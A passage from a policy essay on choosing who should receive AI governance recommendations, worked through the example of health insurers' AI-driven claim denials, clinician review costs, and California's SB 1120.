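Chater and Loewenstein claim, more controversially, that advice to individuals can weaken support for changing the system. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), people who learned that the government could nudge households towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. In a Japanese study, researchers asked randomly chosen households to report what they had done to save energy, and these households then supported a carbon tax less than other households did. Companies seem to have noticed that they can benefit from a focus on individuals.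 The oil company BP promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator, which presented climate change as a matter of individual responsibility.

The journal printed many replies alongside the article. Jiaying Zhao and Frances Chen objected that there was "no solid evidence" that the two kinds of policy generally compete. They cited a meta-analysis that found no consistent spillover, in either direction, from one environmentally friendly behaviour to another. They also cited a study in which people became more supportive of a carbon tax after reflecting on how their own green behaviour fitted their values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had worked in the White House, said he had never seen a nudge displace a larger reform.

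Chater and Loewenstein replied that other senior officials had told them of such cases. But they accepted that advice to individuals can sometimes build support for a rule, and that both kinds of policy are often necessary. They also pointed out that in the experiments by Hagmann and colleagues, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax once people learned how little the nudge would achieve. Anyone who asks a single firm to hold back can apply this lesson by saying how little that firm can achieve alone.

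This evidence comes from households, mostly making choices about energy, so we cannot use it to estimate how often appeals to AI companies weaken support for AI laws. The addressee error also has simpler causes. A consultant hired by an insurer can recommend a new way to review claims but not a new law. The economist Richard Thaler similarly observed, in his reply to Chater and Loewenstein, that researchers can test only what someone permits them to try. A company is also easier to name than the right legislative committee, and asking it to behave responsibly will offend fewer readers than asking for a tax.

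### What an unaffordable request can still do

A request may be worth making even if the addressee will refuse. The open letter made headlines and raised a question that companies then had to answer in public. In the following year, President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. Aguirre mentions all three as signs of progress. The letter may have helped, but the European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier, and the launch of ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

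If an insurer replies that it would gladly keep its reviewers but cannot while its rivals drop theirs, the consumer group can also take that refusal to the legislature as evidence. The hockey player who said he would wear a helmet if the league made him was in effect saying that the request should go to the league. A group that plans to use refusals this way should ask every insurer the same question and publish the answers.

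Some requests are about duty more than results. An insurer's doctor should not refuse to cover a patient's treatment without reading the file, whatever doctors at other insurers do, and it is reasonable to say so. But anyone who makes this argument still needs another plan for patients whose insurers ignore it.

The risk is that a company grants a small part of the request and gets credit for solving the problem. We can judge such a campaign by what it would achieve if every addressee refused. If voters would still learn something, or a legislator would have a stronger case, the request has a second audience, and the writer should keep that audience in mind. If the campaign would achieve nothing, the request should be addressed to someone else.

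### What a trapped firm can afford

A firm that cannot hold back alone can still take steps that do it little harm, such as disclosing how it uses AI. An insurer could publish how many refusals its AI system recommends, how often its reviewers disagree, and how many refusals are reversed on appeal. If it worries that honest figures would look bad when its rivals publish none, it could give them to a regulator first. Many health insurers would first have to collect such figures. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports that many do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

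A firm can also support a rule that would bind its rivals, as critics of Anthropic's retreat urged it to do. This is a good test of whether the firm means what it says about competition. An insurer that blames its rivals for its cuts, but pays a trade association to oppose a common rule, probably prefers things as they are. It could publicly disagree with the association with little risk to itself.

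An insurer would also give up little by promising to restore full review once rivals with most of the market had verifiably done so. To reduce the antitrust risk, it should make this promise to a regulator or the public, not to its rivals.

Finally, a firm can keep the ability to reverse its decision to delegate. Suppose an insurer with 100 reviewers lets AI decide 90% of claims and keeps ten reviewers to decide a random 10% without seeing the AI system's answers. The insurer gives up a tenth of the savings on staff, but it can compare the system's decisions with human ones. It also keeps people who can train others if a law or an agreement requires full human review. Without them, the insurer would struggle to keep a promise to bring that review back.

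### A procedure for choosing the addressee

These steps can turn a diagnosis of competitive pressure into a recommendation that someone might follow.

1. **Name the actor and the act.** "Humans must stay in control" names neither. Someone should be able to check whether the actor has done what the recommendation asks.
2. **State the actor's payoff if its rivals do not follow.** Include lost customers, higher costs and any gain in reputation. If the actor still comes out ahead, it may only need better information.
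3. **Find what would change that payoff.** This could be a fine, a legal duty, a buyer's condition or proof that rivals are holding back.
4. **Find who controls it.** This might be a legislature, a regulator, a large customer, a court or a standards body.
5. **Repeat the test on them.** They have rivals, budgets and careers too. If they would lose by acting, find out what would change that.
6. **Say what would show failure.** Choose the measure, the date and the person who will check before anyone acts.

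The fifth step ends when it reaches someone who has a reason to act whatever the others do. If there is no such person, the recommendation has no theory of change, and it is better to say so than to pick a convenient addressee. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason not to stop at "the government". If the state protects people from an economy that no longer needs them, they come to depend on the state, which may also need them less as it automates.

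### Keeping clinicians in charge of refusals

One example is the recommendation that health insurers should keep clinicians in charge of claim denials. US insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they judge medically unnecessary, and doctors often have to ask for approval before treating a patient. AI can now read these requests and recommend an answer. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states in which 84 percent used AI or machine learning for a range of tasks, including such reviews. Technology companies are competing to sell insurers faster systems.

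The recommendation is not yet specific enough to check, because "in charge" could mean anything from studying a patient's history to clicking a button. A checkable version would require that, before an insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, a licensed clinician reads the patient's record and makes the decision, with the freedom to reject the AI system's recommendation.

To illustrate what this would cost one insurer with invented figures, suppose it has a million members and its AI system recommends 100,000 refusals a year, 10,000 of them wrong. The average treatment costs $2,000. If doctors simply sign the recommendations, a fifth of the wrongly refused patients appeal and win, and each appeal costs the insurer another $200 to handle. If doctors instead spend ten minutes on each case, which costs $25 per case, they catch three-quarters of the mistakes.

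| Effect of careful review | Cost to the insurer per year |
|---|---|
| Doctors' time on 100,000 cases | $2.5 million |
| Treatment for 6,000 patients who would not have appealed | $12 million |
| Savings from 1,500 fewer appeals | −$0.3 million |
| Total | $14.2 million |

The total is about $14 per member, a small part of a typical premium. But a reputation for fair decisions could cost the insurer more, because it would attract people who expect to need expensive care. If these new members raised the average cost of care by 1 percent, from $6,000 to $6,060 per member, the insurer would lose another $60 million. In some markets, insurers with healthier members have to compensate those with sicker ones, which would offset part of this loss. The insurer would gain little from other customers, who can seldom tell before joining how carefully a company reviews claims.

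Asking one insurer to comply is still useful, because the review would help 6,000 of its own patients. But the review is expensive for the insurer and does nothing for patients elsewhere. It is also unclear whether health insurers are in a trap they would all want to escape. If all of them reviewed claims carefully, they would all pay for more treatment, and they might prefer that none of them did. An agreement among insurers is unlikely to solve the problem, because the harm falls mainly on patients rather than on the competing insurers.

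### Changing what a wrongful refusal costs

More appeals would make careful review a better financial choice for the insurer. In a Stanford Medicine podcast, the health law scholar Michelle Mello describes an "arms race" in which insurers use AI to evaluate requests, while hospitals use it to find refusals they could overturn and write the appeals. Many hospitals lack the staff to appeal every case, so AI could help patients. If 60 percent of the wrongly refused patients in the example appealed instead of 20 percent, careful review would cost the insurer $7.6 million instead of $14.2 million.

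But appeals alone would not be enough. Even if every wronged patient appealed and won, careful review would cost the insurer $1 million more than it saved. A penalty for each overturned refusal could make up the difference. It would have to be about $9,500 if 20 percent appealed, but only about $1,700 if 60 percent did. A legislature could set such a penalty, or require careful review and fine insurers that skipped it. Either rule would apply to the insurer's rivals too.

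California's legislators had reasons to act. Insurers denied about a quarter of health insurance claims in the state in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025), and people were angry about it. Doctors also had an interest in the outcome and were already organised, so the patients who stood to gain did not have to organise themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) records that the California Medical Association sponsored the bill and that the state Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0. Three insurers' associations opposed it unless legislators dropped the requirement for a clinician's final approval.

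### California's rule for every insurer

The law, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI system may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI to assist with reviews, but the system may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

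The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that insurers the department supervises must open their tools to inspection, disclose in their written procedures how they use and oversee the tools, and review the tools' performance periodically. Another regulator, the Department of Managed Health Care, supervises the health plans that cover most insured Californians.

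SB 1120 does not cover every health plan or every refusal. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Private Medicare plans also fall mainly under federal rules. SB 1120 applies to plans in Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people with low incomes, only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approvals. The law also does not require a clinician to decide refusals for non-medical reasons, such as missing paperwork or a treatment that the policy excludes.

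Other states are moving in a similar direction. Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* (2026) reports that nearly 30 states have adopted some version of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model bulletin on AI. Twelve have been testing the association's tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems since March 2026. But the association warned that a December 2025 federal executive order had created legal uncertainty about state rules.

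### A signature or a review?

The summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) shows that the state already relied on licensed clinicians for these decisions. So the new law mainly makes clear that software cannot take their place. It does less about clinicians who approve whatever the software recommends, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did at 1.2 seconds a claim.

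At ten minutes each, the 100,000 refusals in the example would occupy about nine doctors full-time. At 1.2 seconds each, one doctor could sign them all in 33 hours, for $5,000. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to show that the doctor had not considered the history. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the law also gives no specific guidance on what audits will involve.

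The procedure's fifth step therefore has to cover the regulators too. The Department of Managed Health Care must check compliance during its periodic inspections of each plan, but it can choose whether to fine a plan that breaks the rules. It can easily check that a doctor signed each refusal, but checking that the doctor read the record takes medical expertise, detailed logs and cooperation from the insurer. The department has fined Blue Shield of California after the company failed 121 times to respond properly to requests for information about members' complaints.

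The department is willing to impose large fines. DMHC (2026) announced a $15 million penalty against Anthem Blue Cross for longstanding failures in handling complaints, and the company must work with an independent auditor for up to four years. That case did not concern AI, and neither California regulator appears to have announced a penalty under SB 1120's AI provisions by early December 2026. Insurers may be complying, or inspectors may not have looked closely enough to find out.

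California has since passed a related law, AB 1979, which from January 2027 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI (Reed Smith, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*). Regulators will face the same difficulty telling whether a clinician has exercised judgement or merely accepted the system's answer.

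### The recommendation, readdressed

The original recommendation can now be split into several requests to different people. California's legislature could require insurers to log how long clinicians spend on each refusal and how often they reject the AI system's recommendation. It could also require regulators to publish each company's results. This would make token review easier to detect and cost the state little. Legislators have already voted for the principle, so to oppose this, the insurers' associations would have to argue against measuring compliance with an existing law.

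Congress could extend the rule to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Until it does, those employers can require careful review in their contracts with the insurers that run their plans. At the cost in the example, an employer with 10,000 people in its plan would pay about $142,000 a year. It would have less reason than an insurer to worry about attracting sicker people, because few people choose a job for the way its health plan reviews claims. Employers would still have to believe that fairer decisions were worth the money, but many could afford them without waiting for their competitors to do the same.

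Insurers themselves should receive the recommendations they can afford to follow, which are to publish their figures, stop opposing the common rule and keep enough clinicians to carry it out.

These requests will have failed if, two years after the logs begin, clinicians still spend only seconds on most refusals and almost never disagree with the AI system. Time alone is a weak measure, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. California patients can ask independent doctors to review a refusal, so regulators should also check whether those doctors overturn fewer refusals. Regulators would need to count every kind of refusal, since an insurer could comply with the rule on medical necessity but refuse the same patients for missing paperwork.
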